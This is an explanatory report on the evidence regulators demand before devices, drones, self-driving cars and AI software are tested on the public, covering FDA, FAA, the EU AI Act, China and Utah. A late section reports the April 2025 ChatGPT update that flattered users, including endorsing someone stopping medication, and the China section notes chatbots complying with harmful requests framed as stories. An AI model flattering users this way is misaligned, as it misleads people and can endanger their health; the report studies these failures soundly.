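A sponsor needs FDA's approval to test a "significant risk" device, meaning one that could pose a serious risk to a participant's health, safety or welfare. The definition specifically mentions implants, life support, and devices of substantial importance in diagnosing or treating disease. The application must include a report of all previous laboratory, animal and human testing, with copies of all adverse information, published or not. This requirement would make it much harder to submit only favorable results if sponsors always complied.

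As with drugs, the sponsor of a device study can begin after 30 days unless FDA objects, but FDA has broader grounds for refusal. It can turn down a device study if it has reason to believe that the risks outweigh the expected benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge to be gained, or that the device does not work.

For other devices, the sponsor gives an ethics board a brief explanation of why the risk is not significant. If the board agrees and approves the study, the sponsor does not have to apply to FDA, though it must still obtain consent, monitor the study and report problems. Stanford's guidance warns researchers that a "non-significant" risk can still be more than minimal. This route is weak because the sponsor classifies its own device first, and a hospital's board may know little about the technology. FDA can overrule both the sponsor and the board, but only if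 it learns of the study.

Devices do not have to go through the three phases of drug trials. A sponsor can begin with an early feasibility study. FDA described this in 2013 as a small trial, generally starting with fewer than ten people, of a device whose design is not yet final. FDA may accept less laboratory evidence than usual if the sponsor would learn little from further bench tests and extra precautions protect the participants. This makes sense for a new heart valve, because surgeons may need to try a few before they know what to change. But a complication that affects a quarter of patients could still fail to appear in the first ten.

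### AI that advises or treats

Many medical AI programs count as devices, so a trial may need FDA approval even if the program never touches a patient. Some advisory software falls outside the legal definition of a device, so these rules do not apply to it.

A diagnostic program can avoid almost all of the device-trial rules if the test is noninvasive, needs no risky sampling, puts no energy into the body, and is not used for diagnosis unless another established product or procedure confirms the result. A silent trial should normally qualify, because nobody acts on the program's answers. Live use is harder to classify. A radiologist who reads every scan before seeing the program's answer provides a real check, but one who sees the answer first and agrees with it 200 times a day may not.

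The table shows how the rules would probably apply to three imagined programs.

| Program under test | Probable route | Main check before the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for tumours on scans, with every finding confirmed by biopsy | Exempt from most device-trial rules | Usually an ethics board |
| Recommends exercises for mild back pain | Non-significant risk | Ethics board |
| Sets insulin doses without a doctor's approval | Significant risk | Ethics board and FDA |

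Under Michigan State University's guidance, ethics boards should consider how researchers propose to use a device as well as the device itself. A chatbot that tells patients whether to seek emergency care is much riskier if they act on its answer at home than if a nurse checks every reply. The same chatbot could therefore need FDA approval for one study but only an ethics board's approval for another.

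This is a sensible way to regulate AI, but it requires someone to predict how people will use the program, and the Oxford experiment with chatbots suggests that even specialists find this difficult.

### What does not carry over to cars and chatbots

Drug trials work well partly because a dose can start near zero. Most drugs have no noticeable effect below some level, so researchers can approach the dangerous range gradually. Self-driving cars have no true equivalent of a low dose. Testing one car instead of a hundred puts fewer people at risk, but a cyclist who meets that car is in just as much danger. Speed is the nearest thing to a dose, because a car at 15 miles per hour has a quarter of the energy it has at 30, but driving slowly provides little evidence of how the car would behave on a freeway. With a chatbot, even the first conversation could contain advice that kills somebody. Its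 developer can limit the topics or the number of users, but neither limit makes a harmful answer less dangerous to the person who receives it.

There is also no conversion factor from simulated miles to real ones. The factor of 6/37 is crude, but it is based on experience with drugs given to both animals and people. A carmaker that divided its simulated mileage by ten would have no such basis for choosing that number.

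Treating one person first and waiting works when harm comes quickly, as it did with TGN1412. The same approach would do little to reveal a fault that makes a car injure someone once every 100,000 miles.

Besides making a drug trial ethical, consent lets researchers know who the participants are, so they can exclude people with weak hearts, check everyone's blood and keep a hospital bed ready. A company testing self-driving cars on public roads cannot keep children off the pavement. A chatbot developer can ask users to agree to a trial, but may not know that a user is 14 or having a breakdown.

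Drug law allows some research without consent, for example on unconscious patients in an emergency. The sponsor must then file a separate application and may not start until FDA authorises the research in writing, even if the 30 days have passed. The researchers must also consult the community where the trial will take place and tell the public about it in advance. Road regulators could reasonably copy these rules, since pedestrians have not consented either. But the emergency exception also requires that the treatment might directly help the patient, and a pedestrian gets no such benefit from a passing test car.

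## What must be shown before a drone flies over people or out of its pilot's sight?

Drones are easier than cars to test at low risk first, the way a drug trial starts with a low dose. A drone that fails over an empty field hurts nobody, so its developer can fly it over farmland for months before flying it over a town. The rules for drones therefore depend heavily on how many people are likely to be underneath.

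In the United States, most commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds come under Part 107, a set of rules the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in 2016. The pilot has to pass a written test, but nobody has to show how reliable the drone is. In return, the pilot must keep the drone in sight and usually below 400 feet, and generally may not fly it over people not involved in the flight.

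### Waivers

A waiver is permission to depart from one of these limits for one kind of operation. The FAA can waive the limits on flying out of sight, over people or over moving vehicles, on height and speed, and on one pilot flying several drones at once. It does not waive the need for a qualified pilot. It also won't use a waiver to let a company carry other people's goods out of sight for pay, so delivery companies have needed other kinds of approval.

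The applicant describes the planned operation and explains why it would be safe. For example, a company that wants to inspect a power line with a drone that flies out of its pilot's sight would explain how the drone will keep clear of helicopters, what it will do if the radio link fails, and how the crew will keep people away from the area below.

Part 107 sets no minimum number of flight hours for a waiver. A single minimum would be hard to choose, because one strict enough for flights over a stadium would prevent a farmer from inspecting his own fence. Applicants can also make up for an unproven aircraft by taking precautions. For example, a drone that stays within a few feet of a power line is unlikely to meet an aeroplane, however little it has flown before.

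The drawback is that the FAA may learn very little about the drone itself. Commercial UAV News reports that the Commercial Drone Alliance, a trade group, said many recent waivers for flights out of the pilot's sight involved little or no assessment of the aircraft's airworthiness. The alliance also pointed out that there had been no reported deaths or mid-air collisions with manned aircraft. That is encouraging, but applying the rule of three requires knowing how many hours the drones had flown. In a joint paper, groups representing pilots of manned aircraft asked the FAA to publish its data on drone operations and incidents (Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association [AOPA], 2025).

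### How hard a drone may hit someone

The FAA (2019) proposed a way for some drones to fly over people without a waiver, and adopted a revised version in 2021. A drone weighing no more than 0.55 pounds needs no impact test, provided it has no exposed blades that could cut skin. For a heavier drone, the manufacturer can show that its impact would injure a person less than a rigid object delivering 11 foot-pounds of energy would, which is about the energy of a one-pound weight dropped from 11 feet. Drones that meet only a looser limit of 25 foot-pounds may fly over people, but not over open-air crowds.

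Under this approach, the manufacturer assumes that the drone will fall on someone and shows how badly it would hurt them. A few laboratory impact tests are enough, so the manufacturer needs no flight record. But a rigid 20-pound drone would reach the 11 foot-pound limit after falling about seven inches, so its maker has to show instead that the drone rarely falls.

### Flying for a certificate

One way to show this is to earn a type certificate, the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. In ordinary certification, engineers check the design against detailed standards for its parts. For some drones, the FAA has instead accepted "durability and reliability" testing, in which the manufacturer proves the design mostly by flying it.

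During these flights the drone must not go out of control, leave its permitted area, fail to complete a flight, or make an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area. FAA (2022) defines "loss of flight" to include a parachute landing outside the recovery area, a definition added after a member of the public asked what the term meant. Once a drone starts the test programme, its manufacturer must report every flight. This rule is useful in an industry where staff of Amazon's drone test programme have reportedly been under pressure.

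The flights must cover the range of weights, winds, temperatures and routes the drone will meet in service, including the worst combinations. The manufacturer must also cause likely failures on purpose, for example by shutting down a motor in flight or cutting the radio link, because a hundred hours of ordinary flying might not include a single motor failure. FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for the Flirtey F4.5, a delivery drone, require tests showing that a probable failure will not make the drone go out of control or leave its permitted area.

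The draft criteria tied the required testing to the population density below the drone. The final criteria tie it to the drone's operating limits, which can include population density. They don't specify the number of hours of testing, which the FAA settles separately with the manufacturer.

A rough calculation shows why the number should rise with the population. The expected number of people hit per flight hour is

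*F* × *A* × *D*

where *F* is the number of times the drone falls per hour, *A* is the area it would strike and *D* is the number of people per square kilometre. Suppose that a small drone strikes an area of 10 square metres, that everyone is outdoors, and that the regulator will accept one person hit per million flight hours. The last column uses the rule of three. These are not the FAA's own figures.

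| People per square kilometre | Most often the drone may fall | Clean flight hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | once in 100 hours | 300 |
| 100 | once in 1,000 hours | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | once in 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | once in 100,000 hours | 300,000 |

In every row, measuring directly how often the drone hits people would take 3 million flight hours without a hit. Counting falls is much quicker because most falls hit nobody.

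In September 2022 the Matternet M2, a small delivery drone, became the first to earn a certificate by this route. The process took about four years, a long time for a product that its maker may want to redesign every few months.

### Scoring the risk in Europe

European regulators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA, for flights that are too risky for the basic rules but not risky enough to need full certification. An international group of aviation authorities wrote it. The operator scores the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and the two scores together determine how much evidence the operator needs.

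The ground score depends on the drone's size and speed and on the population density. Under version 2.5 of SORA, a delivery drone two metres across with a top speed of 30 metres per second would score 6 over a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre. An operator with good test evidence for a parachute can subtract 1. The air risk has four classes, from *a* to *d*, and low flights over a town usually start in class *c*. A ground score of 5 with air class *c* puts the operation at level IV out of six.

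A better parachute could bring the ground score down to 4, but the operation would stay at level IV because of the risk to other aircraft. The operator would have to reduce that risk separately, for example by flying where aeroplanes rarely go.

The same drone, flown without a parachute over farmland with fewer than five people per square kilometre, would have a ground score of 3. With air class *b*, which is usual for low flights in the countryside, it would need only level II.

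SORA links each level to how often the operator may lose control of the drone. The limit is about once in 100 flight hours at level II and about once in 10,000 at level IV. By the rule of three, showing this would take 300 flight hours without a loss of control at level II and 30,000 at level IV. Most applicants rely largely on other evidence, such as design standards, maintenance procedures and crew training. The operator's own declaration is enough for the least demanding requirements. For stricter ones, the operator must provide supporting evidence such as test results, and for the strictest, a competent third party must check that evidence.

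SORA is a sensible compromise between a fixed number of hours and the open-ended explanation in an American waiver. Before applying, an operator can work out roughly what evidence it will need, and choose between gathering more and flying somewhere less risky. But the scores are crude. A district with 600 people per square kilometre scores the same as one with 4,900, where a falling drone would be about eight times as likely to hit someone. DroneUp, an American drone company, wants the FAA to adopt SORA, partly so that manufacturers don't have to repeat tests for each country.

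### The proposed Part 108

In August 2025, the FAA proposed a different solution by publishing a draft of Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights out of the pilot's sight (FAA, 2025). The draft received more than a million comments. Pilot Institute, a drone training company, says a pipeline operator may currently have to manage 20 separate waivers to keep its inspections going.

Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the White House had been reviewing the final Part 108 rule since 10 July and was still doing so on 3 December 2026. Congress had set a deadline of 7 December. What follows describes the proposed rule, which may differ from the final one.

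The manufacturer would declare that its drone meets industry standards that the FAA has accepted. The operator would then apply for a permit or, for riskier work, a certificate. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) gives the limits for each kind of permit, including these:

| Use | Heaviest drone | Largest fleet | Highest population category |
|---|---|---|---|
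| Package delivery | 55 pounds | 100 | 3 |
| Aerial surveying | 110 pounds | 25 | 3 |
| Agriculture | 1,320 pounds | 10 | 1 |
| Flight testing | 1,320 pounds | no limit | 1 |

Category 1 covers flights more than a mile from any group of ten or more people. Category 3 allows flights within a mile of groups of 25 or more. An operator would need a certificate to fly within half a mile of a hundred people. To get one, the operator would need a formal system for managing safety, an FAA-accepted training programme and validation tests.

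The flight-testing permit matters most for a new design. It would let a manufacturer fly an experimental drone without first declaring that it meets any standard, but only in Category 1 areas. The manufacturer would need little prior evidence because few people would be at risk.

A declaration under Part 108 would be stronger than the one Waymo signed in California in 2018, because the manufacturer would declare that it had met an outside standard, not its own idea of what was safe. Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* notes that this arrangement puts the burden and the liability on the manufacturer. The strength of the declaration would still depend on the standard, and the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2025) objected that some of the necessary standards did not yet exist. In June 2025, the standards organisation ASTM began revising one of its standards to support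 Part 108, including the provisions on testing after a design change (ASTM, 2025).

### What 150 hours would show

Before making the declaration, the manufacturer would have to fly the drone for at least 150 hours to test its function and reliability, according to Pilot Institute. The FAA has long required similar flights, also usually for at least 150 hours, before it certifies many ordinary aircraft. The drone figure probably came from there, though passenger aircraft also have to meet far more detailed design rules.

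Even 150 hours without a failure would rule out only drones that fail more often than about once in 50 hours. A drone that failed once in 500 hours would have a 74% chance of completing the test without a failure. If a delivery company then flew 100 of them for four hours a day each, the fleet would match the test's 150 hours in its first 90 minutes, and the company could expect five or six failures a week.

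The proposal therefore relies on other protections too. The drone would need backup power and propulsion, so that a single motor failure would not bring it down. Manufacturers would have to collect flight data, and operators would have to report their flights every month. These reports should quickly reveal a drone that fails once in 500 hours, but only after it has begun working near people. A regulator that wanted to identify such a drone before then could require about 1,500 flight hours without a failure, which ten test drones flying five hours a day would complete in a month.

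### Operators who already have waivers

The proposal would end new Part 107 waivers for flying out of sight. Industry groups want operators with good safety records to be able to carry over their existing permissions, according to DLA Piper (2025). NBAA warns that some drones now flying under waivers would fail the new requirements, and that replacing their hardware would be expensive. It says no safety data justify this.

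The operators have a fair point if they can show thousands of flight hours and a full list of failures, which would be better evidence than a new manufacturer's 150 hours. A past waiver is much weaker evidence because, by the Commercial Drone Alliance's own account, the FAA may never have assessed the aircraft.

Operators would also need the FAA to approve each area where they fly. NBAA calls this "overly cumbersome and not scalable" and wants the requirement removed, because operators must already assess the risks of a new area themselves. The approval may add little for a drone with a long record over similar country. It seems more useful when an operator moves from desert pipelines to a suburb, because the earlier flights show how reliable the drone's motors are but not how it handles cranes, radio interference and people.

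### Fixed routes and open-ended situations

Flight hours are most informative when a drone does the same job every time. If it carries the same camera along the same power line each week, one hour is much like another, as the rule of three requires. After 3,000 hours without a failure, the operator has good evidence that the drone will fail no more than once in 1,000 hours on that line.

A drone's motor is also no more likely to fail when someone is underneath, so the calculation above could multiply the chance of a fall by the chance of hitting someone. This method does not work for a self-driving car, because its most dangerous mistakes often involve people, such as failing to detect a child behind a parked van. The car may drive perfectly on an empty road and make mistakes only when people are present. Driving Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles at 25 miles per hour would take about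 11 million hours, far more than any row in the table of drone hours.

Safe performance in one situation is even weaker evidence of safety in another for a chatbot than for a drone. Ten thousand conversations about colds provide very little evidence of how a chatbot would answer someone having a stroke.

Some of a drone's work is open-ended too. A drone that lowers parcels into gardens has to cope with washing lines, trampolines and dogs. To judge how well it does so, a regulator should count its deliveries and the number of different gardens they covered, because hours in the air don't measure this.

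The hardest thing to show is that the drone can avoid other aircraft. A thousand flight hours in which no helicopter came near don't show that the drone would have avoided one, so the number of encounters is a more useful measure. Encounters are rare, so a developer would have to stage most of them. If the drone avoided a collision in all of 300 staged encounters, the rule of three would give about 95% confidence that its failure rate was at most 1%.

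Under Part 108 as proposed, drones flying away from airports, busy airspace and the most crowded areas would not have to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Those aircraft would have to give way to the drones instead. Developers would therefore not have to prove the ability that is hardest to test. But the pilot of an old crop duster, for example, would have to spot a small drone from a moving cockpit, and nobody would have to show beforehand that pilots can do that. Ryan reports that the FAA reopened public comment on this part of the proposal in January 2026, and that congressional auditors later found gaps in the agency's planning for preventing collisions between drones and manned aircraft.

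## What must be shown before AI software is tried on the public?

A company needs a regulator's permission to test a new drug, but in most countries it can release a new chatbot to millions of people without permission. The closest thing to a general rule for testing AI on people is Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The article sets conditions for testing a high-risk system "in real world conditions" before it goes on sale.

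### Which systems Article 60 covers

Article 60 originally covered only the AI uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to AI in products such as medical devices and toys. Many online copies of the Act still show the older text. The article does not cover an ordinary chatbot unless its developer intends it for one of these high-risk purposes.

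The Act exempts most research and testing before release, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, but not tests in real-world conditions. A company can therefore test a recruitment program on last year's applications without involving the authorities, but it has to involve them to test the program on current applicants.

Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The requirements for selling high-risk systems apply later, from December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Most of the technical standards behind those requirements did not exist in October 2026, so a company that runs a trial today is checking its program against unfinished rules.

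A company may also have a reason to skip the trial. Until December 2027, the Act seems to require less of a company that starts selling a recruitment program straight away than of one that tries it out first. Data protection and discrimination law would still apply to both.

### A plan and 30 days

Before the test, the company writes a plan that describes what the test is for, how, where and for how long it will run, which people it will involve and how staff will monitor it. The company sends the plan to the national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products comply with EU law. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved. In countries whose law does not recognise approval by silence, the company must wait for a decision.

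American drug trials have a similar 30-day rule, but the FDA's reviewers use that time to check full toxicology data, whereas Article 60 requires companies to give the European authority only a plan. It does not require test scores, a minimum period of earlier operation or a list of past failures. A company could meet its conditions with a program that had never processed a real case, though the authority can ask for more information.

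The Commission, the EU's executive, could change this, because the Act requires it to specify what the plan must contain. *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a list on a Portuguese government website, includes this specification among the rules the Commission must adopt, but the Commission does not appear to have adopted it by early December 2026.

In November the Commission adopted rules for regulatory sandboxes, programmes where a company develops and tests AI under an authority's supervision. According to the recitals in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), finishing a sandbox programme does not count as approval to sell the system. The rules do not specify what a plan for a test outside a sandbox should include.

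Requiring the results of a silent trial would be sensible. The kidney program that Kwong and colleagues tested marked every kidney as needing surgery, yet it could have gone into live use with clear objectives, trained doctors and a well-written plan.

The company must also register most tests in an EU database. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex IX* lists what the company must enter for an Annex III system: an identification number, contact details, a short description of the system, a summary of the plan, and later any suspension or termination. None of this shows how well the system performs. By default only the authorities and the Commission can see the entry, so a job applicant cannot look up which employers are testing software on applicants.

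### Consent and reversal

People must give informed consent before they take part in a test. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* sets out what the company has to tell them, including the purpose of the test, how long it will last and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They may refuse, or leave at any time, without giving a reason or being put at a disadvantage. Police may run a test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and their personal data must be deleted afterwards.

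Consent means less when refusing feels risky. Someone who badly wants a job may suspect that refusing will count against them, even if the consent form states otherwise.

The reversal rule may protect that applicant better. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. A recruiter can put a wrongly rejected applicant back on the list, but only if someone notices the mistake before the job is filled.

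Reversal works less well for the medical products that the EU added in 2026. A doctor can disregard a suggested dose of insulin, but nobody can take back a dose a pump has already delivered. A test of a fully automatic pump would therefore seem to fail this condition, even if the pump had performed excellently in earlier studies.

A test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. Officials may inspect without warning. The company must report any serious incident and act immediately to reduce the risk. If it cannot reduce the risk, it must suspend or end the test.

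These safeguards are a fair reason not to set a threshold, because a poor program does limited damage if staff catch and undo its mistakes. The protection then depends on how carefully the staff check. Article 60 requires them to have suitable training and authority, but does not require the company to show beforehand that they catch errors. The company could test this cheaply by planting wrong answers among the program's outputs and counting how many the staff notice.

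### Cars and aircraft under Article 60a

In July 2026, the European Union also added Article 60a, which covers AI in products such as cars, trains and aircraft. Each member country may decide whether to allow real-world tests under the article. A country that allows them must adopt its own framework and notify the Commission before using it.

| | Article 60 | Article 60a |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Recruitment software, medical devices | Cars, trains, aircraft |
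| Testing plan | The authority approves it or lets 30 days pass | The company and the authority must agree on it |
| Entry in the EU database | Required | Not required |
| Informed consent | Required | Required |
| Longest test | Six months, plus six | Six months, plus six |
| Ability to reverse decisions | Required | Not required |
| Minimum track record | None | None, unless the country sets one |

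Leaving out the reversal requirement makes sense, because nobody can reverse a car's decision not to brake. But Article 61 still applies to the participants' consent, and it requires the company to tell them how to request a reversal.

Consent is the harder problem. The Act defines the subject of a test as a person who participates in it. If that included a cyclist who meets a test car, no company could lawfully test on a public road, because it could not get consent from everyone the car meets. Countries will surely read the definition as covering only the passengers. The consent rule would then not protect people outside the car, so national frameworks will need another way to protect them.

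The time limit may also be too short for cars. Nuro's trial in California, for example, would not have fitted into a year.

Article 60a requires the frameworks to ensure a high level of protection for health and safety, but it lets each country decide what evidence that takes. One country could copy California's 50,000-mile requirement while its neighbour accepts a plan and a closed-course demonstration. Developers would then have a reason to start in the country that requires less.

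### China's question banks

China's rules for generative AI are much more like an exam. A company whose service could influence public opinion must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before releasing it to the public, and the filing includes a safety assessment. The national standard for such assessments, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It builds on TC260-003, a technical document that a Chinese standards committee published in February 2024 with these minimums:

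| Test | Answers checked | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covering 31 kinds of risk | At least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last row stops a chatbot from passing by refusing everything. The samples are large enough to catch a model well below the standard. A model that really refuses 90% of the questions it should refuse has less than a 1% chance of reaching 95% on a sample of 300. One that refuses 93% has about a 10% chance.

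Under TC260-003, the company builds its own question banks, so it can influence how hard they are. A chatbot may refuse a blunt request for something illegal but comply when the same request takes the form of a short story. If the bank contains only blunt requests, a 95% refusal rate shows little. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Chinese officials also put questions to the models themselves, which should make an easy bank less useful to the company.

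A chatbot can also meet the overall pass mark despite a serious weakness. Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, business misconduct and people's rights. Only two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine, and a bank of 2,000 questions needs just 20 on each. A random sample of 1,000 would then include about 20 of those 40 questions. A chatbot that got all of them wrong would lose two percentage points and could still pass. A separate pass mark for each kind of risk would prevent this, though the bank would need many more medical questions for a reliable result.

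China's thresholds apply to public release. They do not cover what a company should show before a small trial with a few hundred patients, which officials in Utah have been deciding.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets companies apply for "regulatory mitigation", a waiver of particular state rules while they try out an AI product. The 2024 law that created the programme requires applicants to show that they have the technical expertise and money to run the test and a plan for monitoring its risks, that the possible benefits may outweigh those risks, and that the test is suitably limited. The law doesn't set a minimum number of test cases or a minimum score.

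Doctronic, a startup whose AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, was the first company to use the programme for prescribing. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had given regulators a comparison of its AI with human clinicians on 500 urgent-care cases. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of the cases, or all but four. With a sample of that size, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2%.

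That is a good result, but on a somewhat different task. In urgent care the main question is what is wrong with the patient. When someone asks for more blood-pressure tablets, the program has to check whether the tablets still suit them, for example whether their kidneys have got worse or another doctor has prescribed a drug that interacts with them. A test on 500 past renewal requests, some with a hidden reason to refuse, would have been more relevant.

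Doctronic's pilot made up for some of this by having physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error would rule out an error rate above about 1.2% in that class.

In October 2026 Utah added three more pilots, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). They cover acne prescriptions, refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. The acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because Nolla Health's AI starts a treatment instead of continuing one that a doctor chose. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the AI is already prescribing.

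The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla a 12-month waiver only for the services in its proposal, which includes a safety protocol. The agreement states that Utah is not endorsing or approving the technology. Patients whom the AI physically harms can still sue under any law that the agreement does not waive. As under Article 60, permission depends mainly on a plan and safeguards, and most of the evidence about prescribing to real patients will come from the pilot.

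*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes how physicians' involvement decreases during the pilot. The last column of the table below uses the rule of three and assumes that the physicians find no unsuitable prescription.

| Patients | What a physician does | Rate of unsuitable prescriptions still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before it takes effect | 3% after 100 patients |
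| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | 0.6% after 500 patients |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

A possible error rate of 3% would be alarming for heart drugs but is tolerable for acne, because Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Most mistakes would cause a rash or leave the patient with a cream that does not work. The short list therefore protects patients more than the first 100 reviews can.

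The figures also depend on the physicians catching every mistake. If they see the same photographs and patient's answers as the AI, they may miss the same things, such as a pregnancy the patient did not mention. Following up with patients a few weeks later would reveal some mistakes that reviewing the prescription would not.

Reaching a set number of patients is by itself a poor reason to loosen the checks. If physicians had rejected 15 of the first 100 prescriptions, the stage should not end at the hundredth patient. A simple rule would allow the next stage only after, say, 100 consecutive prescriptions without a serious correction.

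Small samples reveal problems slowly once the pilot reaches its last stage. Suppose 1% of prescriptions are unsuitable and a physician checks 20 a week. The physician has only an 18% chance of seeing an unsuitable one in any given week, and would need about 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Developers' own release gates

Developers set most of the pre-release requirements for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focuses on help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Staff test whether a new model has reached a dangerous level of ability in each area. If it has, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it can release the model. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's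 leadership, which decides.

In these tests a low score counts in the developer's favour, so careless testing can make a dangerous model look safe. A model that can complete a dangerous task once in every 20 attempts on average has a 36% chance of failing 20 tests in a row, but a user who tries 100 times will almost certainly succeed. The developer therefore has to show that its testers tried as hard as a determined criminal would, which is much harder than reporting a score.

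In May 2025, Anthropic released its new model, Claude Opus 4, with stricter safeguards as a precaution. It had not established that the model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. This approach rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe, because the public would be harmed if a dangerous model were released with weaker safeguards.

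A company can decide that its model meets its own safety requirements without any outsider's agreement, and it can change those requirements. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, although the rival's release is not evidence that OpenAI's own model is safe. OpenAI must say publicly that it is relaxing them and judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

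### Government access before release

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models before release, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission can investigate a model, but developers do not have to wait for its approval before release. The unit that would evaluate the models had 36 staff in July, Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is too few to examine every new model closely, so the unit would do better to concentrate on the few most capable ones.

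In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

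Access to a model lets officials look for dangers, but the developer still doesn't know what result would be acceptable. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A developer can therefore hand over a model without knowing which test might delay it, and the public cannot tell whether a model released on time had passed any test. Officials have a good reason to keep some test questions secret, because developers could train on them, but that does not justify hiding which dangers they test for or how bad a result has to be before they object.

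### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Developers' release checks and the government's interest both focus on catastrophes, so a model with a more ordinary fault can still reach the public. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million users a week. The new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and supporting someone's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

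*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why OpenAI released the update. It had done well in automated tests. OpenAI had also tried it on a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version, and the users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured flattery, so the testers had no test result to support their concern. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

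The comparison with a small group of users was a real-world trial, but what it measured could not reveal the flattery. People tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them, so the flattery probably improved the result. Testing on a hundred times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The update's training had a similar weakness. It relied more on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thought this had weakened the influences that kept flattery in check.

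OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, let some users choose to try new versions early, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when the numbers looked good. Although a fixed threshold cannot easily include a tester's feeling that something is wrong, a company can require its staff to investigate it before release. Here that might have taken a few days, since the testers could have written some foolish plans, asked both versions for an opinion, and counted how often each one approved.

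## When does a change or an accident reset the record?

Hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT before OpenAI's April 2025 update made it flatter them. Their experience, though a good record of the old version, was a poor guide to how the new one would behave. Every operating record has this limitation, because it describes particular versions of a system in particular settings.

Waymo changed its software many times and used more than one model of car over its 271 million driverless miles, so no single version drove all of them. The total is good evidence that Waymo's way of approving new versions works, but weaker evidence about the version it will release next month.

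A setting can also change without anyone intending it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and called the outage a "novel challenge". The cars could cross junctions with dark lights, but so many asked remote staff for confirmation at once that some waited in the road and added to the congestion. Millions of miles of ordinary driving on the same streets had not tested the service under these conditions.

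### Seven changes that need approval in California

Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, a company that already holds a driverless testing permit must apply to modify it before making any of these changes:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher
- a new geographic area
- different days or hours of operation
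- lifting or altering a restriction, such as one on driving in heavy rain
- a new make or model of vehicle

Before applying, the company must have driven 25,000 miles with a safety driver for light vehicles, 10,000 for low-speed vehicles or 250,000 for heavy ones. The light and heavy figures are half of what a first driverless permit requires. The miles must come from throughout the operational design domain, but the rule sets no minimum for the new part. A company adding night driving could therefore drive most of its 25,000 miles by day.

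The California DMV explains that a modification needs fewer miles because it "builds upon the original application", which included a safety case and test results. This is a sensible reason, but the reduction is the same whether a company has driven 50,000 miles or 50 million, and whether the change is small or large.

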